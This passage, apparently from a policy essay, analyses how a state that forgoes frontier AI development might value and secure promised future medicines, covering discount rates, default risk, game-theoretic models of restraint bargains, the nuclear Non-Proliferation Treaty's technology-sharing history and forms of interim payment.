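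But the yield overstates the state's preference for early money, because part of it compensates lenders for the chance that they won't be repaid. That chance doesn't affect how much a cured patient in 2041 matters. In global health, analysts have commonly used the 3 per cent discount rate from a 2003 WHO guide for all countries. Haacker, Hallett and Atun (2020), in *On Discount Rates for Economic Evaluations in Global Health*, argue that this is too low and recommend at least 5 per cent for low- and lower-middle-income countries.

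Political leaders may be much less patient than their finance ministries. Suppose a president has a 15 per cent chance each year of losing office and cares only about what happens before then. If the country's discount rate is 5 per cent, the president's is 1.05/0.85 − 1, or about 24 per cent. At that rate, the break-even benefit after 12 years is 25 units for each unit lost. Few leaders are this selfish, and some want to be remembered for a cure. But Alesina and Tabellini showed in *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt* (1990) that even a government with sincere aims may borrow too much if it expects opponents with other priorities to spend the money later.

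Different discount rates can also cause the two sides to misjudge each other. A frontier state using a 3 per cent rate may think an offer of 4 units of later benefit for each unit lost is generous, while a restraining state using a 10 per cent rate needs 6.3. Interim payments could close the gap relatively cheaply because the restraining state places a higher value on early money.

### The dispute over pure time preference

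Most economists accept that uncertainty and rising incomes are reasons to discount. They disagree about *δ*, which reduces the value of a benefit even if it is certain and the people who receive it will be no richer. Ramsey called this "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination. The argument for setting *δ* at zero runs roughly as follows:

1. A year of good health does the person who lives it as much good in 2041 as it would in 2027.
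2. A government should give equal weight to equal amounts of good, whenever people receive them.
3. Other reasons for preferring early benefits, such as risk and economic growth, already have their own place in the calculation.
4. A further discount for time alone would therefore give some people less weight without a good reason.

Cowen and Parfit (1992), in *Against the Social Discount Rate*, mainly defend the third step. They argue that each of the usual reasons for discounting concerns something that only tends to accompany the passage of time. Distant benefits are often less certain, for instance, but some are more certain than near ones, so a government should discount for uncertainty rather than for time. To show what discounting for time itself would imply, they describe a 21-year-old who is about to die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted an extra helping of dessert. Even at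 1 per cent a year, one death in Cleopatra's time would count as much as more than 400 million deaths 2,000 years later.

Kenneth Arrow rejected the second step in *Discounting, Morality, and Gaming* (1999). He thought each generation may give its own interests some priority, much as parents may favour their children, and that a positive *δ* is a way to express this. Cowen and Parfit had answered a similar argument. They accepted that people may have special duties to those close to them, but argued that this does not entitle them to impose serious harm on strangers, and that concern for strangers need not shrink by a fixed percentage every year.

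Arrow's other objection is that a zero rate would require too much sacrifice from people today. If investment is productive and countless future people have an equal claim, each generation may have to save most of its income for them. In Ramsey's own example, a family with an income of £500 should save about £300. Cowen and Parfit would limit how much any generation can be required to sacrifice. This would protect people today without treating a later death as less bad than an earlier one. A larger *μ* also reduces the saving required, because it gives less weight to gains for people who will be richer.

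William Nordhaus objects to deriving *δ* from ethics. In *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), he argues that the rate should fit the returns that people actually demand on their savings, and he uses a *δ* of 1.5 per cent. On this view, a democratic government should not impose philosophers' views about patience on its citizens. His critics reply that people's impatience about their own lives is little evidence of what they owe to others, especially those not yet born, who can't take part in any market or election.

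Freeman and Groom consider both 0 and 0.5 per cent plausible and keep 0.5, partly because there is little good evidence on what the public wants. For projects that affect several generations, they recommend publishing the undiscounted benefits year by year, so that people can discuss fairness separately.

For a medicine that arrives in 12 years, the choice of *δ* has a modest effect. Raising *δ* from zero to 0.5 per cent increases the break-even benefit by about 6 per cent, and raising it to 1.5 per cent increases the benefit by about 20 per cent. Over a century, a *δ* of 1.5 per cent would more than quadruple it. Many of the people who go without frontier AI in 2027 will still be alive in 2041 to use the drug, so for them the decision is closer to saving for old age than to sacrificing for another generation.

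### Discounting health like money

Treating health differently from money can change the result much more. The Green Book that Freeman and Groom reviewed had a separate discount rate of 1.5 per cent for health, which omits the growth term *μg* and leaves only pure time preference and the allowance for catastrophe. The reasoning is that an extra healthy year, unlike an extra pound, does not mean less to a rich person.

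Holmes points out that people can't trade or save health as they can money. Health economists measure health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where a year in full health counts as 1. Since no year can count for more than 1, Holmes thinks many people would accept slightly worse health now to be healthier when they are old. Matthew Taylor, a colleague in the same discussion, starts from the more familiar observation that people generally want good things sooner, partly because their circumstances may change before they can enjoy them.

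If a state discounts its lost income at 5 per cent but the medicines at 1.5 per cent, the break-even benefit for a 12-year wait and an even chance of success falls from 3.6 to about 0.7. Most of the fall comes from assuming that the medicines bring benefits permanently, since at 1.5 per cent even very distant years add a lot to the present value. If the benefit came all at once in year 12, the lower rate would reduce the amount required by only a third.

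Keeler and Cretin (1983), in *Discounting of Life-Saving and Other Nonmonetary Effects*, gave the best-known argument against two rates. Imagine a programme that costs $1 million and yields 100 healthy years whenever it runs. With costs discounted at 5 per cent and health at 1.5, it looks better the longer it waits:

| Start | Present value of cost | Discounted healthy years | Cost per healthy year |
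|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $1,000,000 | 100 | $10,000 |
| In 1 year | $952,000 | 98.5 | $9,670 |
| In 20 years | $377,000 | 74.2 | $5,080 |

The same comparison will favour another delay next year and every year after that, so a ministry that followed it would never treat anybody. Keeler and Cretin concluded that analysts should discount costs and health effects at the same rate.

Gravelle and Smith (2001), in *Discounting for Health Effects in Cost-Benefit and Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, defend a lower discount rate for health when its monetary value is rising. People generally pay more for health as their incomes grow. If a healthy year is worth $50,000 now, the programme's benefits exceed its cost by $4 million. If that value rises by 3.4 per cent a year, which is the gap between the two rates, starting a year later reduces the present value of the net gain to $3.97 million, so delay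 is a mistake. The ratio of cost to healthy years is misleading because it omits the value of each healthy year.

Freeman and Groom recommend a version of this that needs only one discount rate. An analyst would convert each year's health benefits into money, assume the value of health grows by about 2 per cent a year, and discount the result at the same rate as everything else. For the tuberculosis drug, $100 million of treatment at today's values would be worth about $132 million in 2041. At a 5 per cent discount rate, its present value is $67 million, instead of $50 million if the value of health stays constant.

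Keeler and Cretin's calculation is still a useful warning for anyone drafting a benefit-sharing agreement. If the contract measures the supplier's performance by cost per healthy year and discounts health at a lower rate than money, the supplier can improve its score by delivering late, unless the contract also fixes delivery dates.

### Present bias

With a constant discount rate, a government that prefers one plan to another today will still prefer it next year, if nothing else has changed. Many people are less consistent. They may prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow but also prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. This extra weight on the present is called present bias. In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), David Laibson modelled it by multiplying the value of everything after the current period by a factor *β* below 1, on top of ordinary discounting.

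If *β* is 0.7, a state might refuse a bargain that is good for it. Suppose closing its frontier programme costs 10 units this year and brings later medicines with an ordinary present value of 13. The state would gain 3, but with present bias the medicines feel worth only 0.7 × 13 = 9.1, so it refuses. It may sincerely promise to sign next year, because a cost of 10 next year feels like only 7 today, which is less than 9.1. When next year comes, the cost is immediate and the state puts off signing again.

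A state can make the opposite mistake when the benefits come first. A state without a programme loses little at first by promising not to start one. If it receives 4 units for signing and its later losses have a present value of 5, the bargain leaves it 1 unit worse off. With present bias, the losses feel like only 3.5, so the state signs and may regret it a few years later. That regret would make it more likely to leave the agreement, which would also harm the frontier state.

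A state can behave inconsistently over time even if its officials deliberate for months and each citizen is consistent. Jackson and Yariv (2015), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, showed that when people have different discount rates, any way of combining their preferences that respects unanimous wishes is inconsistent over time unless one person dictates the choice. Elections add to the problem because each new government may give special weight to its own years in office. Requiring a legislature to approve an agreement twice, some months apart, might catch some of these mistakes, but it would also give opponents another chance to block a good bargain.

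### When nobody knows the right rate

Martin Weitzman showed in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998) that a government that can't decide between discount rates of 1 and 7 per cent should average the present values those rates give, rather than discount at the average rate, 4 per cent.

| Wait | Value of 1 unit at 1% | Value at 7% | Average | Equivalent single rate |
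|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 0.887 | 0.444 | 0.666 | 3.4% |
| 30 years | 0.742 | 0.131 | 0.437 | 2.8% |

The equivalent rate falls as the wait gets longer. At 7 per cent, a benefit in the distant future is worth almost nothing today, so nearly all of the average present value comes from the possibility that the rate is 1 per cent. The effect on the break-even calculation is larger for a benefit that starts in 12 years and continues permanently, because it includes many distant years. With an even chance of success, the required benefit is 2.4 units a year if the rate is equally likely to be 1 or 7 per cent, and 3.2 units if the rate is certain to be 4 per cent.

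Christian Gollier pointed out that the same method gives the opposite result if the government compares values at the end of the wait. One unit invested for 12 years grows to 1.13 at 1 per cent and 2.25 at 7 per cent. The average, 1.69, is equivalent to a rate of 4.5 per cent, and this rate rises as the wait gets longer. In *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted When Discount Rates Are Uncertain?* (2010), Gollier and Weitzman resolved the conflict by accounting for how much people will value extra money in each case. Their result supports rates that decline over time if differences between the possible rates persist.

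How far discount rates should decline over time is an empirical question. Britain adopted declining rates in 2003. Using data on British consumption from 1830 to 2025, Freeman and Groom found that ordinary ups and downs in growth were too small and too brief to justify much of a decline. Lasting uncertainty about growth could justify lowering the rate by 0.75 percentage points over a century. Their recommended schedule stays at 3 per cent for the first 30 years, so uncertainty would not lower the rate for a medicine due in 12 or 17 years. The decline would matter for an agreement that keeps bringing new medicines for generations.

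### Faster growth from AI

If AI makes people much richer, consumption growth (*g* in the Ramsey formula) goes up, and a promise of later benefits loses value. If consumption grows by 10 per cent a year, the formula gives a discount rate of 0.5 + 1.25 × 10 = 13 per cent. The break-even benefit over 12 years then rises to 8.7.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* that this should already affect markets if investors expect such growth. People who expect to be rich soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes interest rates up. Expecting a catastrophe would also push rates up, because people have less reason to save if they may not live to spend the money. They also find that long-term interest rates, after inflation, tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. In an early version from 2023, they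 inferred from low rates that markets did not expect transformative AI within the next few decades.

Current rates don't suggest that investors expect rapid growth either. In June 2026 British inflation-protected bonds yielded 2.2 per cent over 30 years, close to Freeman and Groom's estimate for an economy that grows by 1.5 per cent. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) found that long-term American bond yields fell, on average, around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. One would expect yields to have risen if each release had convinced investors that rapid growth was coming, although the fall could also mean that they became less worried about extreme outcomes.

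Critics of the argument doubt that bond prices are a good test. Other forces, such as central banks' purchases and demand for safe assets, can hide a change in expected growth. An investor who foresees a catastrophe has little reason to bet on it, because there may be no time to enjoy the winnings. The gains from AI could also go to relatively few people, in which case everyone else would have no more reason to discount the future than before, even if average consumption rose quickly.

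If the AI boom mostly benefits the frontier states, a restraining state's own growth may stay at 2 or 3 per cent, and the Ramsey formula then gives it a fairly low discount rate. But the boom could still raise interest rates worldwide, including the state's own borrowing rate. A health ministry using the Ramsey rate and a finance ministry using the borrowing rate could then reach opposite conclusions about the same offer.

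A boom could also increase what the frontier states are able to share. If it raised the restraining state's discount rate from 5 to 13 per cent, the promised benefit would have to be about 2.4 times as large to keep the same present value relative to the loss. An agreement that covers every new drug for a list of diseases might grow that much, because the number of drugs can increase, but a promise of one drug or a fixed sum would not. The boom would also raise the income the state could have earned from its own frontier model.

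## Whether the promise would still be kept

The break-even figures include an even chance that no drug works, but not the risk that the frontier state withholds one that does. That risk lowers the expected benefit further. If the frontier state has a 5 per cent chance of abandoning its promise each year, the chance that the promise survives a 12-year wait is 0.95^12, or 54 per cent.

| Yearly chance of default | Promise survives 12 years | Promise survives 17 years | Break-even benefit, 12-year wait | Equivalent discount rate |
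|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 3.6 | 5% |
| 1% | 89% | 84% | 4.1 | 6.1% |
| 2% | 78% | 71% | 4.6 | 7.1% |
| 5% | 54% | 42% | 6.6 | 10.5% |
| 10% | 28% | 17% | 12.7 | 16.7% |

The last column gives the discount rate at which a benefit with no default risk would be worth the same today as the risky one. With a 5 per cent chance of default, that rate is 1.05/0.95 − 1, or 10.5 per cent, so the default risk has about the same effect as adding five points to the discount rate.

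The table does not include the risk that the frontier state cuts off the medicines after supply begins. If it might do so in any later year, while the restraining state kept bearing its losses, the break-even benefit in the 5 per cent row would rise from 6.6 to 14. A clause that ended the restraint whenever supply stopped would bring it back to 6.6, but only if the restraining state could then recover what it had given up.

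### Why waiting weakens the promise

In 2027 the restraining state can threaten to restart its programme if the frontier state cheats. By 2041 its engineers have found other work and its chips are obsolete, so the threat is much weaker.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying AI restraint, distinguishes two measures of how far behind a follower is. Calendar lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. Catch-up time is the number of months the leader could stand still and remain ahead. A state that was six months behind when it stopped in 2027 would have a calendar lag of 14 and a half years in 2041. Its catch-up time would probably be shorter, because the amount of computing needed to reach a given level keeps falling. But the state would still have to obtain the chips, perhaps from the state it was threatening.

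Suppose the restraint is worth 10 units a year to the frontier state at first, and this value falls by 15 per cent a year as the other state drops behind. Supplying the medicines costs 3 units a year. The bargain looks good in 2027, but the restraint is worth only 2.7 units a year after eight years and 1.4 after 12. The frontier state would get the most valuable years of restraint first, and would have to supply the medicines when further restraint was worth less to it than they cost.

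A good record in the early years is weak evidence that the frontier state will keep its promise later. In the tuberculosis example, no drug wins approval until 2037, so for ten years the frontier state has nothing to withhold, and a state that intends to cheat will behave just like an honest one.

### A race between two states

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, used game theory to ask when a leader and a follower would keep such a bargain without a court or world government to enforce it. They marked the July 2022 draft as preliminary, and GovAI's *International institutions and agreements* page still listed that version in June 2026. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, November 2022) presents a separate model of when states deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe.

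The July model has two states, each with a stock of AI knowledge, and the leader starts some number of discoveries ahead. They play an unlimited series of rounds:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1 unit.
2. A state that does research makes a discovery with probability *ν*. It also has a chance *φ* of causing a failure, such as an accident, which costs each state *λ*.
3. Each discovery that extends the leading state's knowledge has a chance *θ* of being transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation. The race then ends. Nobody knows beforehand which discovery it will be.
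4. Whichever state has more knowledge decides how much of it to share.

Each piece of knowledge yields *α* units a round. If only one state has it, that state gets the full amount, and if both have it, each gets half. The state that reaches transformative AI gains *τ* in every later round and the other loses *κ*. Each state values a payoff one round away at *δ* times the same payoff now. Stafford and Trager set this discount factor at 0.95, a discount rate of about 5.3 per cent a round.

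Under the bargain, the follower stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares one older piece of knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same, but it keeps transformative AI for itself. If the leader ever fails to share, or the follower ever does research, cooperation ends for good and both return to racing, though a follower that falls far enough behind may drop out. This punishment, which game theorists call a grim trigger, works only if each side would lose more from the race than it could gain by cheating.

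#### Why the gap has to be 2

In one of their examples, *ν* is 0.4, *θ* is 0.1, *α* is 0.9, *τ* is 1 and *κ* is 4. The expected loss from failures (*λ* times *φ*) is 0.25 a round for each state that does research.

| Leader's lead, in discoveries | Follower | Leader | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cheats | Would cooperate | Race |
| 2 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Bargain holds |
| 3 or more | Would cooperate | Cheats | Race |

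A follower that is only one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to stop. A leader that shares a discovery gives up half of 0.9 units, or 0.45, in every later round, which has a present value of 0.45 × 0.95/0.05 = 8.55 units. If it refuses to share and starts a race, it risks losing transformative AI, and winning is worth 5 units more than losing in every later round. With a lead of two discoveries, that risk is large enough that the leader shares. With a very long lead, it has almost no risk of losing, and the extra accidents would reduce its payoff by only about 2.7 units, so it keeps the discovery to itself.

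Higher stakes can therefore make cooperation easier. When Stafford and Trager reduced the harm to the loser from 4 to 1, the leader preferred to cheat whatever the size of its lead. In other cases, a long lead does prevent a race. If each discovery is worth little, a distant follower gives up without compensation. If accidents are harmful enough, even a leader far ahead will share to stop the follower from causing them.

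The example suggests that a late benefit could quickly undo a bargain. The leader has a 0.4 chance of a discovery each round, so it makes one every 2.5 rounds on average. If it didn't have to share anything until much later, its lead would soon grow from two discoveries to three, and by then it would rather cheat.

It also gives governments that want an offer a reason to build up a frontier programme first, because a state too far behind to threaten anyone gets no offer.

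### Why money fails where technology works

The leader could simply pay the follower to stay out. A lump sum fails if no court can enforce the deal, because the follower can take the money and carry on with its research. Regular payments fail for a less obvious reason:

1. The leader keeps making discoveries and shares none of them, so the gap grows.
2. At some gap the follower would give up racing even without payment, and the leader stops paying.
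3. The follower foresees this and plans to restart just before the gap gets that large.
4. The leader foresees the restart and stops paying earlier still.
5. The same reasoning applies at each smaller gap, until neither side is willing to sign.

If the leader shares its technology, the follower stays as close behind as it was at the start. The follower can then still restart a race that the leader has reason to fear, so the leader has to keep sharing.

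The argument against payments does not hold in every case. If discoveries are rare, the payments end so far in the future that the follower has no reason to restart early. Stafford and Trager found conditions under which both kinds of deal hold, and others under which only payments do. Sharing technology has the advantage over payments when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far away.

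It also matters a lot whether a distant follower is dangerous. In Stafford and Trager's model, any state that does research can cause a failure that hurts both. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead assumes that the risk of disaster depends on how far the most capable developer has moved ahead of safety research, so a follower adds no risk until it takes the lead.

Either assumption may be right, depending on the threat. If the worry is that a model could help someone make a pathogen, a restraining state that restarted AI development in 2041 might soon match a 2030 system that was already dangerous, so the frontier states would still have a reason to keep their promise. If the worry is loss of control over the most advanced systems, the frontier states could ignore the restart and save the cost of the medicines.

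Fudenberg and Koh also show that firms are more likely to restrain themselves if they are patient and can see each other's progress. When new capabilities stay hidden until deployment, a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. They study two competing firms with no payments between them, but they think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

### Is a licensed medicine technology or cash?

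Neither paper considers medicines, so any answer is an inference. For enforcement, a tuberculosis drug seems to work much like cash. The restraining state benefits from the drug, but its engineers learn nothing about training frontier models, so it falls further behind with every year of restraint. Cash may even be more useful, since a government could spend some of it to keep a research team together.

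The drug does resemble shared technology in that the frontier state can't take back the knowledge once local manufacturers have the recipe, the test data and working equipment. If the frontier state then broke its promise, the restraining state would lose only the drugs that had not yet arrived.

A restraining state also has some leverage that does not depend on AI. Under certain conditions, World Trade Organization rules let governments authorise local production of a patented medicine without the owner's consent. If a frontier state refused to license an approved pill, the restraining state might copy it anyway. This threat would be as strong in 2041 as in 2027. It works better for simple chemicals than for antibodies, which are hard to copy, and it does not help if the supplier keeps the discovery secret or never develops it.

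The restraining state might not know that it had been cheated. Stafford and Trager examined a version of their model in which the follower cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader must share one at fixed intervals. If nothing arrives on the due date, the follower can't tell bad luck from cheating. Some bargains survive under the right conditions, though bad luck can always make one collapse. Bad luck is common with medicines, so a health ministry that had received no tuberculosis drug by 2041 would find it hard to prove that the frontier state's companies had neglected the disease.

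The deal would be stronger if it also included technology. The frontier states could share AI methods that are several years old, for example, to stop the gap from growing. But the more easily the restraining state could resume frontier AI development, the more secure its access to the medicines would be, and the less the frontier states would get in return.

### Promises not to attack and promises to pay

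*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its rivals in advance that it would not destroy them if AI gave it overwhelming power. The paper identifies two obstacles, both of which also affect a promise of medicines.

A shift in power could make the promise easier to break. A penalty that matters to the United States today may matter little to a country that AI has made much richer and stronger. If that country no longer needs other states, it may not care what they think. For medicines, however, the same wealth makes the promise easier to keep. A bill of $100 million a year would be a minor expense for a country whose economy had doubled in size, so it might pay because cheating wasn't worth the trouble.

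The other obstacle is that intentions may change. New leaders may not share their predecessors' aims, and the same leaders may change their minds once they have more power. The United States will hold four presidential elections between the signing in 2027 and the drug's arrival in 2041. The US government replaced the 2023 guidance on discount rates, which contained no promise to foreigners, within weeks of a change of president. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the country seemed to gain from it. Voters might not punish a leader for keeping cheap medicines at home either.

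A government can make a promise more believable by accepting a cost. Patell and Guest sort these costly signals into four kinds by when the government incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what it does later. The last column applies their scheme to medicines, which they do not discuss.

| Signal | When the sender pays | Weakness in a promise not to attack | In a promise of medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
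| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its word | The penalty must exceed the gains from domination | The penalty must exceed what the supplier saves by defaulting |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | A state that plans to attack will pay it too | A supplier that plans to default will pay it too |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | A state that plans to attack will pay it too | Says little about intentions, but is a real benefit if the restraining state receives it |
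| Reducible cost | At once, with some returned if it keeps its word | The sum may be tiny beside the gains from domination | The sum can match the value of the medicines |

Tying hands, or accepting a penalty for breaking a promise, carries over best to benefit-sharing agreements. In Patell and Guest's formal model, the threat of a penalty restrains an aggressive state only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from attacking. No treaty could set a penalty as large as the gain from dominating the world. But a frontier state that withheld $100 million of treatment would save at most about that much, so a reliably enforced penalty of $150 million should be enough. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement in an AI race is more stable when the first side to break it gains little, and withholding a tuberculosis drug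 would not help a frontier state win a race.

Reducible costs, such as money in escrow, carry over for the same reason. A sunk cost does not become more informative, because a frontier state that meant to cheat would still spend money on a signing ceremony or a new research institute if this secured years of restraint.

Patell and Guest also describe foreclosure guarantees, which make breaking the promise difficult or impossible. A guarantee against attack could mean building AI systems that lack certain dangerous abilities, but rivals would struggle to verify that no other systems existed. A guarantee about medicines could be much simpler. Before the restraint began, the frontier state could pass a law under which every new tuberculosis drug patent automatically included a free licence for the restraining state. A later government would have to repeal the law openly to default, whereas it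 could break an ordinary promise just by failing to act. The law would also bind the companies that own the patents, which a promise between governments might not, but it could not make a company develop the drug.

The restraining state doesn't need to be certain that the promise will be kept. Patell and Guest stress that measures too weak to reassure a rival that is sure it will be attacked may be enough for one that is unsure. A government weighing a promise of medicines can calculate how much such measures help. If a law and a penalty cut the yearly chance of default from 5 to 2 per cent, the benefit needed to break even falls from 6.6 to 4.6.

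### Signing before the outcome is known

A frontier state should be willing to promise the most while it is still unsure of winning. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) compares such a deal to insurance, which you can't buy for your house after lightning has struck it.

In Forethought's example, the United States and China are equally likely to win. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both care about the order of magnitude of what they get, so each would accept a guaranteed 100 units instead of the gamble. An equal split would give each 5,000.

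With the same assumptions, one can calculate the largest share a leader would give up for certainty as its chance of winning rises:

| Leader's chance of winning | Most it would give up, out of 10,000 units |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9,900 |
| 90% | 6,019 |
| 99% | 880 |
| 99.9% | 92 |
| 100% | 0 |

A restraining state should therefore sign early. But restraint pushes the leader's chance of winning towards 100 per cent, and a leader that promised 2,000 units when its chance was 90 per cent will regret it at 99.9 per cent. The early bargain is worth having only if something makes the leader keep it. Forethought thinks damage to reputation and one-off sanctions are often too weak to do this when breaking the deal is attractive. The example also concerns two great powers, whereas a middle-income state with almost no chance of winning starts near the bottom of the table.

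One remedy is for both sides to grow at the same pace, so that neither gains a decisive lead and each can retaliate against small breaches. A two-tier agreement rules this out, because one side stops developing frontier AI. Forethought also considers AI systems that would enforce the terms even against the state that built them, but concedes that leaders may not trust systems so strange and untested.

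The two states could also renegotiate in stages. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew what the continent's resources would be worth. Forethought warns that whichever side is stronger at the review will get better terms, and that both may race to improve their position before it. In the tuberculosis example, a review in 2032 would come when the drug was still in trials and the restraining state had fallen five years further behind. The frontier state could then demand more restraint for the same drug.

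Small, reversible steps would protect the restraining state better at first. It could pause its programme but keep the chips and the team, and break them up only after the frontier state had passed the licensing law and started to pay for local trials. If the frontier state missed a step, the restraining state could restart the programme. It could do so easily in 2029, but by 2037, when the first approval was due, it would have little left to restart.

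### Article IV of the nuclear treaty

An optimist could reply that a frontier state would keep its promise. States keep most of their treaties, and a frontier state has thousands of other agreements that depend on its good name. It would be foolish to risk them over a few medicines. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) seems to support this view, since many states have gone without nuclear weapons under it for more than half a century.

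The promise to share technology was a late addition to the treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states that lacked it. Other governments objected to a permanent division between states with nuclear weapons and states without them, and several of the objectors could have built a bomb within a decade. The superpowers revised the text from the second half of 1967, and the UN General Assembly approved it in June 1968. Article IV commits all parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses.

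Historians disagree about whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty was really a trade. Stafford and Trager discuss a 2014 study by Swango, which argues that the United States did not commit itself to helping states that renounced the bomb, and was willing to share nuclear technology with some that stayed outside the treaty. They answer that the promise was essential in persuading states without nuclear weapons to join, whatever Washington intended. Both claims can be true, which should worry a restraining state, because it may give up its programme for a promise that the supplier never considered binding.

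#### What arrived

Some help did arrive through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which advises countries on matters such as reactor safety, cancer treatment and crop breeding. But its fund for technical cooperation depends on voluntary contributions, and countries outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, such as Pakistan, also receive assistance.

Nuclear suppliers became more cautious after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Gibbons found that most major suppliers then made their help conditional on joining nonproliferation agreements, and that the prospect of civilian technology persuaded some states to join the NPT. Suppliers also agreed on export controls to keep sensitive equipment from spreading. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, has repeatedly complained at the treaty's review conferences of undue restrictions on exports for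 peaceful purposes. In 2008 the supplier states exempted India from one of their main conditions, although it has nuclear weapons and never signed the NPT. Countries that had kept their side of the bargain saw the exemption as a reward for staying out of the treaty.

The suppliers had reasons for caution. Several studies found that states receiving civilian nuclear assistance are more likely to pursue weapons, though one of them, by Fuhrmann, also found that joining the NPT makes a weapons programme less likely. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a lively debate over whether the system built around the IAEA has done more harm than good. A tuberculosis drug carries no comparable risk, so a supplier could not withhold it on those grounds.

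Article V of the treaty is closer to a promise of future discoveries. It offered states without nuclear weapons the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, at a price that excluded research costs. Engineers at the time hoped to use these explosions to dig canals and release natural gas. The United States abandoned its programme in the 1970s and the Soviet Union stopped in the late 1980s. No state without nuclear weapons ever received such a service, because the technology never became useful enough to share rather than because the superpowers broke their promise.

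#### Why the treaty lasted

Reputation is only one possible reason the NPT has lasted despite these disappointments. Many states without the bomb had protection from a nuclear-armed ally. Their restraint also gave them an immediate benefit, since each was safer if its neighbours stayed non-nuclear too.

Civilian nuclear technology also left many non-nuclear states able to build weapons later. A 2004 UN report counted almost 60 states that were running or building power or research reactors, and at least 40 that could have built weapons at fairly short notice without the treaty. The suppliers therefore had a continuing reason to keep these states satisfied, as the leader does in Stafford and Trager's model. A state that gave up frontier AI in exchange for medicines would be unable to resume developing it after 14 years, so the NPT's survival is weak evidence that the state would receive the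 medicines.

The wording of Article IV also made default hard to prove. It set no amounts or dates and did not require suppliers to provide any particular reactor or training course. When a developing country complained of restrictions, the supplier could reply that it was already allowing the fullest exchange that safety permitted. A medicines agreement could be much more precise, for example by requiring the supplier to apply for a medicine's approval in the restraining state within 90 days of applying at home. An arbitrator could check the application dates against the regulators' records.

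## Interim payments: forms, size and conditions

An arbitrator could check a cash payment even more easily than an application date, because the only question is whether the money arrived. But none of the AI proposals described so far includes a payment meant to cover the wait for discoveries. Dennis and colleagues come closest. They list the starting date for redistribution as an open question and ask whether the least developed states should get quicker aid.

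Several of the benefits they and others have suggested could still fill the gap. Royalty advances and supplies of existing medicines would be new to AI agreements, but publishers and health donors have long provided them.

| Form | Earliest arrival | Cost to the frontier state | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cash | Weeks | The full amount | Later payments |
| Advance on royalties | Weeks | The full amount, minus later deductions | Nothing, unless the advance is repayable |
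| Shares in AI companies | Months, though income may take years | The market price | Shares registered on its territory, by freezing them |
| AI services run on its own computers | Days | Running costs, usually below the list price | Everything, on the same day |
| AI chips | Months | The market price | Spare parts and support |
| Existing medicines | Months | Manufacture and delivery | Later shipments |

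### Cash, advances and shares

O'Keefe lists cash among the benefits that frontier states could share, as do Dennis and colleagues. A government can spend cash on clinics, roads or debt repayment, so it will usually prefer $10 million in cash to $10 million worth of computing time. Vaccine makers already pay yearly for access to influenza samples.

The money could come from one frontier state or from several. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes AI development funds run through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks. Its model is the Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in poorer countries. A joint fund protects the recipient if one donor drops out. But donors to the Facility negotiate new contributions every four years, so a similar AI fund would need three rounds of pledges during a 12-year wait.

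The best-known plan for sharing AI profits would pay too late to serve as an interim payment. Under the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and others proposed in 2019, AI companies would promise in advance to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of world output, so a health ministry would have no money from it in 2028. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that the clause could instead slow a race between developers. In that paper's model, developers deploy unsafe AI early because whoever comes second gets almost nothing, and an equal split of the winnings removes this pressure.

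OpenAI's history also suggests that promises about distant profits are easy to change. The company originally capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to a non-profit. In October 2025, before any investor had reached the cap, it completed a restructuring that removed the cap and gave the non-profit a stake of about 26 per cent instead.

With an advance on royalties, the agreement would give the restraining state a share of a future drug's sales, and the frontier state would pay part of that share now. As with an author's advance, the restraining state would receive no further royalties until its share of sales had covered the advance. If the drug failed, it would keep the money. However, the advance reduces later payments, so a large one weakens the restraining state's reason to stay in the agreement.

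A state that agrees to stay out of the frontier AI industry could be paid in shares, which could rise in value with that industry. Dennis and colleagues describe a multilateral version of the AI Growth Bond, proposed by Casey, Roy and Rockall (2024). A group of governments would buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes giving equity to countries that stay outside a joint project to build artificial general intelligence but remain in good standing.

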